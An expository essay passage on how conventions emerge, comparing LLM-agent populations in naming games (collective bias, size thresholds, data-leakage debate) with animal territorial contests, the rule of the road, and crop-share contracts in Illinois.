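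Larger populations were more predictable in which word they chose. Flint and colleagues ran GPT-4o populations of four increasing sizes that chose between "White" and "African", and the proportion of populations that settled on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. Every model and word pair had a threshold size above which all the populations that reached agreement chose the same word. Two agents were enough for Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall", while QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

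The direction of a population's bias can also depend on its size. Llama populations reversed their members' preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents. In a small group, a few chance matches can establish either word before the agents' later responses have much effect. Chance moves the overall shares less in a larger group, so agreement takes longer and the later responses have time to push the population towards the word they favour.

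When all 1,000 runs end the same way, the probability of the other outcome is very likely below about 0.3 per cent. Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model to find out what happens as the population grows without limit. The model tracks the share of the population in each state rather than individual agents.

### The mean-field equation

Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*. When two agents meet, each adds the meeting to its memory and forgets the oldest one if the memory is full. Let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

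d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The term −*x*ₖ represents agents who had memory *k* before their latest meeting. For every kind of meeting, the double sum adds how common it is (*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ) times the chance that it produces memory *k*. If more agents arrive at memory *k* than held it before, the share of agents with that memory grows. Each of the 1,365 memories has its own equation of this form, and the model's measured probabilities determine every *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

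A version with only two memories shows why certainty can emerge without any initial preference. Suppose an agent remembers a single word, A or B, and says it at its next meeting. If its partner says the same word, the agent keeps it. If the words differ, the agent ends up with A with probability *c*. With *x* as the share who remember A, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *x*² + 2*cx*(1 − *x*) = (2*c* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*).

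When *c* is 1/2, the share of A has no tendency to rise or fall. When *c* is 0.51, the share rises from any mixed state, so an infinite population always settles on A. A finite population of *N* agents can still settle on B by chance. If the agents start evenly divided and one of them updates at each meeting, the population settles on A with probability 1/[1 + (0.49/0.51)^(*N*/2)].

| Number of agents | Probability that A wins |
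|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 24 | 62% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

These agents start exactly balanced, and their only bias is a one-percentage-point lean in how they respond to a mismatch. That bias determines which convention a group of 1,000 adopts, though a test of first moves would not reveal it.

### Two kinds of near-certainty

In the two-memory example, A always wins in a large population because agreement on B is unstable, so a few A users are enough to start a shift. But the same word can win every time even when both words are stable. All the runs begin with empty memories, and if that starting point lies in one word's basin of attraction, a large population will always settle on that word. The other word would persist if the population already agreed on it.

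Flint and colleagues tested for this by calculating whether small departures from full agreement grow or die out. The values they list indicate that agreement on either word is stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, for eight pairs with QwQ, and for only two with Llama. The GPT-4o populations that always chose "African" could therefore have kept "White" if they had started out agreeing on it, while large Llama populations would have abandoned it.

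In a few cases, large populations don't settle on one convention. Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", for example, can keep using both words indefinitely because agreement on either one is unstable.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use a stricter test, counting a shared pattern as a norm only if different communities can reach different patterns from similar starting conditions. Above Flint and colleagues' threshold, repeated runs all produce the same word, so that word does not count as a norm, even if the other word would be stable once established. This is a reasonable way to study arbitrariness, but it makes a pattern's likelihood part of the definition. A pattern that is certain to arise then cannot be a norm, however stable its alternatives. It seems better to ask separately whether another convention could last and how likely a population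 is to reach it. By that standard, GPT-4o's "African" is a convention because the other word could also last, even though populations are almost certain to settle on "African".

### The data-leakage dispute

The text used to train language models probably includes research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues' agents may have reproduced what that research reports. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on a single option.

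Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the game with unusual symbols would not help because its structure would still be recognisable. A completely new game might, but researchers would first have to invent one worth studying. They also object that the simulation code discards an agent's other words after a match, so the code itself makes further matches on the same word more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked the models whether the instructions described a game against one player or a whole population, and the models always said one player. Knowing that two players should stick to a successful word does not explain how 24 agents come to agree, because the population would remain divided if every pair kept its first successful word for good. They also point out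 that the theory of coordination games gives no reason to choose M over Q, that the favoured word differs between models, and that Llama 3.1 populations abandon an established word spontaneously.

Given Barrie and Törnberg's argument, agreement among these agents is poor evidence that they would have discovered coordination without examples of it in their training data. According to the reply, agents following a known optimal strategy would have kept the established word when faced with a committed minority. But an agent that understood coordination games would drop a word once enough of its partners stopped using it.

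The objection is much weaker against the finding of collective bias. General knowledge of coordination games applies equally to both words, so it cannot explain why one of them wins 40 times out of 40. The preference presumably comes from training, in the sense that training shaped how the model responds to each word, but that is no reason to doubt that the bias exists.

Later work also answers the complaint about the code. In Flint and colleagues' model, agents forget only their oldest meeting and discard nothing after a match, yet nearly all populations reach agreement.

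### Comparison with people and simpler agents

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve smaller models that anyone can download, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. Conventions formed reliably with ten of the models, but never with Qwen1.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B in the standard version of the game.

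Small changes to the set-up could reverse these results. Llama 3.1-8B populations always reached agreement when the instructions described the agents as self-interested. Populations of Microsoft's Phi-3 usually reached agreement, but never when the same agent description appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

In the standard version, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, which gave them a possible focal point. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order. Seven of the eight models still reached agreement in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to agree in one run out of three and was much slower in the others. Even with shuffled lists, the populations agreed between 2 and 28 times as fast as the simple agents of the classical naming game. Bin Tareaf attributes this speed to all copies of a model sharing the same preferences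 among the names.

Unlike a group of strangers, copies of one model seem to resemble people who all find the same option salient. They can partly coordinate before they interact, so the speed of agreement is a poor measure of how much they have learned from interaction.

The models also differed from people in how large a minority was needed to change an established name. The human threshold was about a quarter of the group. Bin Tareaf tested minorities of 10 to 40 per cent in nine of the models that form conventions. Two models switched at 20 per cent, two at 30 and three at 40. The other two did not switch at any size tested.

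### Memory and choice of partner

Agents that remember nothing cannot build a convention unless they already share a strong preference. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) gave groups of ten agents a choice of ten invented labels. None of the 45 runs without a record of earlier meetings, across five models, ended in agreement. All 90 runs reached agreement at least briefly when agents had a record of the last three or ten meetings, but it did not always last. Populations of Qwen2.5-14B were in agreement at the end of only 6 of their 18 runs, while those of the smaller and larger versions of the same model each ended all 18 in agreement.

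Remembering more past meetings can make agents less likely to agree. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* reports 432 games on eight networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. The agents were copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), and their first choices were spread almost evenly across ten letters. On networks with short paths between agents, neighbours chose the same letter in 99.6 per cent of late meetings when agents remembered two meetings, but in 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten. Agents with a longer memory still have evidence of letters that others have since abandoned.

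On networks with tightly connected clusters, a long memory made agents settle sooner, but different clusters often settled on different letters. In the human naming game, too, neighbours could agree without the whole group agreeing.

In the same experiment, best-reply learning predicted the agents' choices better than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers gave 240 of the same histories to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), each model made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. In large groups, though, the remaining differences may be enough to produce different conventions.

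Saab and Abdallah also varied who met whom in populations that mixed four models. When agents with a memory met only partners with similar preferences, 21 of 126 runs ended in agreement, compared with 78 when the same number of meetings took place between randomly chosen agents. Partner choice favoured one convention in the hawk-dove simulations, but here it mainly allowed several to persist.

Seeing more of the population may not help agents reach agreement either. Flint and colleagues cite work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents could see the whole group's state, but groups above a certain size failed to reach agreement. In Flint and colleagues' own experiments, agents saw only their last five meetings, and most populations reached agreement at every size tested. The predictability of large groups therefore depends on how agents get their information as well as on size.

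### Can separate populations still differ?

Flint and colleagues' finding that outcomes in large groups are nearly certain applies when identical agents start with empty memories, choose between the same two words and meet at random. It is compatible with evidence that conventions vary from one population to another, such as Ashery and colleagues' populations of 24, which settled on several different letters when they had ten to choose from. Even in Flint and colleagues' setup, a group below the threshold size can settle on either word. Large groups can also differ if they run on different models, as the results for "her" and "his" show. Where both words are stable, two large populations of the same model can differ permanently if they inherited different words.

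Agents outside the laboratory may also follow a different learning rule. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analyses 1,201 names that AI agents chose for themselves. The agents built these names from capitalised pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12", and used only 256 distinct pieces. In the study's proposed model, a newcomer copies each piece from one of the last thirty names or, occasionally, invents a new one. If a fifth of recent names contain "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers use it.

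Under random copying, a popular piece becomes more popular only by chance. Separate populations would drift towards different fashions even if they were large, and occasional inventions would keep replacing old fashions. The agents in the naming game behave differently because they earn points for matching and usually choose the word they have met most often. This moves a population towards a single word, and any shared bias in how agents respond to mixed evidence then pushes every run in the same direction.

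## Observation of animals and societies

Researchers cannot rerun the history of an animal population or a country to see how often another convention would have emerged, or check whether the four symmetry conditions held at the start. In the field, they can still swap two animals' roles and see whether the result of their contest changes. They can also compare many populations to see which conventions are common, although related species and neighbouring countries are not independent observations.

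### The butterfly that arrived first

In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker proposed that animals could settle contests by ownership even if owners were no stronger than intruders and did not value the site more. Ownership would then be a shared signal, like a coin toss. Biologists call such a signal an uncorrelated asymmetry.

Two years later, Nick Davies published what looked like a perfect example. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. When another male flies down from the canopy, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and the intruder leaves. Davies spent the summer of 1976 in a wood near Oxford with a net, a notebook and a stopwatch, and later described his experiments in an interview that Sridhar (2018) published as *Revisiting Davies 1978*:

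- When he removed an owner, a newcomer always took over the patch and defended it, so intruders did want these sites.
- When he released the original owner after a newcomer had settled, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes.
- When he released owners onto empty patches, they quickly took them back.
- In five cases, he managed to slip a second male onto an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two males met, they fought much harder than usual.

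The second experiment is the most important because the same two butterflies swapped roles and the result was reversed. The last experiment suggests that contests are short only when it is clear which butterfly was there first. But being kept in a net might have weakened the original owners, and taking back an empty patch doesn't show that they could still win a contest.

Later studies of the same species mostly contradict Davies. For *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983), Wickman and Wiklund filmed fights that averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and then became shorter. In field observations described in Leimar and McNamara's *Game theory in biology* (2023), an owner that left for a while typically took the patch back from the male that had moved in.

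Davies's result may have arisen because his captives cooled down in the net while the newcomers warmed up in the sun. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled this out in experiments on two populations and also rejected the idea that ownership is an arbitrary cue. They suggest that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

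Motivation matters too. abugblog's *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) describes an experiment in which Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund let pairs of males compete for a large sunspot in an outdoor cage, then removed the winner for 30 minutes. During that time, 30 of the losers repeatedly met a female and another 30 were alone. When the winner returned, half of the males that had met a female beat it, while most of those that had been alone lost again. Both groups had held the sunspot for equally long, so a rule that the latest resident wins cannot explain the difference.

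The sites are also valuable, since Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents mated about twice as often as non-residents. In Davies's wood, by contrast, sunspots were so plentiful that most males eventually got one, "almost like seats on a bus". Davies still thinks this explains why intruders there gave up so quickly, but says he accepted the arbitrary convention as an explanation too readily.

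Even the marks researchers use to identify the butterflies may affect who wins. Davies never checked whether the colours of his felt-tip marks mattered. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* cites a later study in which males marked red were more likely to win than males marked green.

In *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, Takeuchi (2016) questions whether these encounters are contests. Butterflies have no weapons, and there is no good evidence that males can tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Takeuchi argues that each male chases the other in case it is a receptive female, and leaves when this seems too unlikely. If so, the hawk-dove game does not describe these encounters, regardless of which male usually stays.

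### Other residents

Contests in some other species also depend on more than who arrived first. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of birds and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. Under a pure convention, the advantage would switch as soon as both sides recognised the new owner. The gradual increase makes more sense if birds value a territory more as they get to know it.

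The zebra spider is a better candidate for an arbitrary rule. Jacques and Dill (1980), in *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, watched females on an artificial laboratory wall. Stationary spiders won 74 of 80 contests (92.5 per cent), while wandering spiders won 84 of 224 (37.5 per cent), mostly against other wanderers. The spiders had little reason to value one piece of wall over another. They stayed in one place for about six minutes on average, and stationary spiders won just as often when they were full as when they were hungry. Spiders that wandered less were no more aggressive. However, Jacques and Dill warn that some spiders in the field keep to a small area, so knowing that area may be useful.

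Biologists may also have underestimated how often animals follow conventions by studying only the contests that turn into fights. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) describes a study of cichlid fish that excluded the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight. If residents had won only 60 per cent of the remaining fights, they would still have prevailed in 98 per cent of all encounters. However, an animal that leaves an occupied territory may never have meant to challenge the owner.

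Animals could follow a convention of respecting ownership even if owners are stronger than intruders. But Kokko and colleagues accept that the 2004 experiments on speckled wood butterflies don't fit a model in which equally strong intruders respect ownership. They suggest that males of this species always fight, and that residents win because strong males have already become residents.

### Spiders that give up their homes

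The standard example of the host-guest convention in nature is *Oecobius civitas*, a tiny Mexican spider that lives on the undersides of rocks. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) summarises J. Wesley Burgess's observations. A spider driven out of its hiding place often enters another spider's. The occupant leaves without attacking to find a new hiding place, and may displace a third spider. This can continue until one of them finds an empty hiding place.

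American Scientist describes a mathematical model in which animals search at random for a site they need to breed. Owners are more likely to win a fight, and the loser can never breed. Giving up a site can be a stable strategy if animals are likely to survive another search and owners have only a small advantage in fights. The ownership strategy can also be stable when survival is high, so the model explains how the spiders' behaviour could last but not why they adopted it when other species didn't.

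The example is also weaker than its fame suggests. Burgess reports that occupants leave when a disturbed spider arrives, but does not show that they leave because they are owners. An occupant might treat the arrival as a sign of danger. An experiment like Davies's, in which the same two spiders exchanged roles, would be better evidence.

Kokko and colleagues knew of only one other reported case of the host-guest pattern, in captive goldeye fish, and *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes the pattern as almost nonexistent in nature. By contrast, researchers have found that residents have an advantage in animals from sea urchins to mammals.

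### Why is ownership so common?

If the two conventions were interchangeable, about half of the species that follow one of them should follow the host-guest convention. Few are known to do so, which needs an explanation even allowing that related species may have inherited the same behaviour.

An early answer was that the host-guest convention would leave no time to breed, because each new owner would soon have to move again. A displaced owner could also return as an intruder and reclaim the site. These arguments apply to a nest or territory, but much less to a single item of food, which the winner can eat at once.

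According to Skyrms, small differences in value or fighting ability break the symmetry. Suppose that, in the earlier hawk-dove game, a host who plays hawk against a dove gets 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because it knows the site. If half of hosts and half of visitors start as hawks, a host gets 0.55 on average as a hawk and 0.4 as a dove, while a visitor gets 0.5 as a hawk and 0.4 as a dove. Under replicator dynamics, aggression therefore spreads faster among hosts. Once more than two-thirds of hosts are hawks, visitors do better by yielding, and the population reaches the ownership convention. It reaches the same convention from any mixed state in which hosts and visitors are equally aggressive, however small the bonus is.

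Such a bonus affects which convention is likely to emerge without making the host-guest convention unstable, since a host facing a hawk still does better by yielding. It can explain why the ownership convention is common even if researchers rarely detect a large difference between owners and intruders. But this explanation requires the bonus to favour owners in nearly every species. Intruders might value a territory more, because an animal without one may be unable to breed. An owner that loses its territory faces the same risk, so this doesn't obviously favour either side.

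Kokko and colleagues don't assume any difference in strength. In their model, owners breed, while animals without a territory, called floaters, either wait for an owner to die or challenge one. An owner is aggressive with probability *x* and a floater with probability *y*. If both are aggressive, they fight, each wins half the time, and the loser dies with probability *d*. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time. The number of floaters per territory settles at

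*n* = (1 − *a*)/(*f* + *vdxy*),

where *a* and *f* are the death rates of owners and floaters from causes other than fighting, and *v* is the number of occupied territories a floater inspects per unit of time. Most hawk-dove models treat the value of a territory and the cost of fighting as fixed. Here they depend on how often other animals fight.

The table shows what this means for a single floater when *a*, *f* and *d* are all 0.5, *v* is 10 and owners always defend their territories.

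| | Other floaters always challenge | Other floaters never challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Floaters per territory | 0.09 | 1 |
| Vacancies found per unit of time | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting a territory by waiting | 94% | 50% |
| Chance of getting one by challenging every owner | 81% | 65% |

A floater does better to wait when other floaters fight, because many of them die and vacancies are easy to find, but better to challenge when the others wait. Floaters therefore end up challenging some of the time, which Kokko and colleagues call partial respect for ownership. Owners, by contrast, have more reason to defend a territory when there is more fighting, because fewer floaters are left to threaten it and it becomes more valuable.

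Kokko and colleagues then chose 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and inspection rates. They started each population with everyone always fighting and calculated where evolution would lead.

| Result | Populations |
|---|---|
| Full or partial respect for ownership | 592 |
| Everyone still fights | 398 |
| Host-guest convention | 10 |

In the ten host-guest cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which is very unlikely in nature. Differences in strength somewhat increased respect for ownership but were not necessary for it. In one example, intruders challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When half were born strong and always beat weak opponents, the figure fell to 23 per cent, because 94 per cent of owners were strong, compared with 48 per cent of floaters.

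The host-guest convention is stable in this model whenever full or partial respect is, so ownership remains a convention. Neither full respect nor the host-guest convention involves fighting, so they produce the same death rates and number of floaters and are equally efficient. Partial respect is less efficient because some animals still die in fights. Many populations can therefore reach a form of ownership that is less efficient than the host-guest convention.

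This is the most complete of these explanations, since it shows how ownership could predominate without a built-in advantage for owners. But the figures depend on starting from universal fighting, and populations that start from other behavior can reach the host-guest convention under the same conditions. The 592 cases also come from arbitrarily chosen parameter values, so they are not an estimate of how many real species should respect ownership.

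*Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, by Smead and Forber, addresses a harder version of the puzzle. If ownership is only a convention, it should be rare, because the host-guest convention is more common in the simulations where visitors choose their hosts. Smead and Forber answer that the stakes are often high. If a host that yields to a hawk also loses a home worth 0.5, for example, it gets −0.3 instead of 0.2. Fighting gives it 0, so it will fight, and the host-guest pattern is no longer self-enforcing. Ownership then prevails because it has no stable alternative, so it is not a convention.

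Smead and Forber add that a conventional norm can have started as something other than a convention. In the example, if the loss later fell below 0.2, the host-guest pattern would become self-enforcing again, but the population would already respect ownership and have no reason to change. Ownership would then be a convention, although it had no viable rival when it arose. This account fits nests and breeding territories well. It is less convincing for zebra spiders, which seem to lose almost nothing by moving to another part of the wall.

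Human ownership is harder to classify because it covers much more than keeping what one has found. *The continuing evolution of ownership* reports that people usually pass resources on to others. Hunters of large game share with their group, people in hierarchical societies give to those of higher status, and modern law recognises whoever holds the title. *Ownership and Convention* reports experiments in which people mostly treated property rules as conventional, though they didn't accept every possible rule as a genuine property norm. These experiments examined how people think about property today, not how likely ownership was to arise.

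### Which side of the road

The rule of the road comes closer to a choice between equivalent conventions. Neither side is better for a country with no land borders and no cars yet. Both rules have lasted, and about a third of the world's people live in countries that drive on the left.

Young traces the spread of driving on the right in Europe to the French Revolution. Before then, carriages in France kept left and pedestrians kept right, and the left had become associated with the privileged classes. After the Revolution, France adopted the right for symbolic reasons, and Napoleon's armies took the new rule to the countries they occupied. It then spread roughly from west to east. Portugal, whose only land border is with Spain, changed after the First World War. Austria changed province by province, starting in the west, and Vienna changed only when Germany annexed the country in 1938.

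Neighbouring countries influenced governments more than they influenced individual drivers, who still had to match the other drivers in their own country. About 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right in 1955, but the government ordered one anyway, and the whole country switched on 3 September 1967. By then Norway and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. Gambia, Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana, all former British colonies with neighbours that drove on the right, switched from left to right between 1965 and 1974.

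Trade can influence which side of the road a country drives on as much as shared borders can. In 2009, Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left so that its people could import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand.

A government can switch everyone to the other side of the road at once, so the number of individual errors needed to leave a convention hardly matters here, unlike in models of stochastic stability. Countries' choices are also not independent. Many countries drive on the left because Britain ruled them, and much of continental Europe drives on the right because of France and Germany. The number of countries on each side is therefore weak evidence of how likely isolated populations would be to choose left or right.

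### Crop shares in Illinois

Conventions can also determine how people divide what they produce. Under a crop-sharing contract, a farmer works someone else's land and pays the landlord a fixed share of the harvest. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2001), Young and Mary Burke studied such contracts in Illinois, using a 1995 survey of several thousand farms. In over 98 per cent of the share contracts, the landlord received one-half, two-fifths or one-third of the harvest, and the farmer kept the rest.

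Most contracts in northern Illinois gave landlord and tenant half the crop each, on better and worse farms alike, while tenants in southern Illinois usually received three-fifths or two-thirds. Soil quality varies a great deal from farm to farm, and one would expect the shares to vary with it. If a tenant could earn the equivalent of 72 bushels an acre elsewhere, a landlord whose land yields 160 bushels an acre would need to offer only 45 per cent of the crop, while one whose land yields 120 would have to offer 60 per cent. If both offer half, the first tenant gets 80 bushels an acre and the second gets 60 for similar work.

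Young and Burke explain this by combining competition with custom. In their model, landlords and tenants care about what a contract pays them, but they also prefer terms that are common nearby. If the preference for local terms is strong enough, farms with different soils use the same contract, and the usual shares change abruptly between regions instead of varying gradually with the soil.

The uniformity within each region is good evidence of a convention, because soil quality alone would produce many different shares. The difference between the regions is much weaker evidence that they could have settled on other shares. Northern land is generally more productive, so landlords there would probably get a larger share even without any custom. The three contracts also favour different people, and an equal split may appeal to both sides for its own sake. The contracts are equally efficient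 only if the tenant's share doesn't affect how much the land produces, but a tenant who keeps two-thirds of any extra crop has more reason to work hard than one who keeps half.
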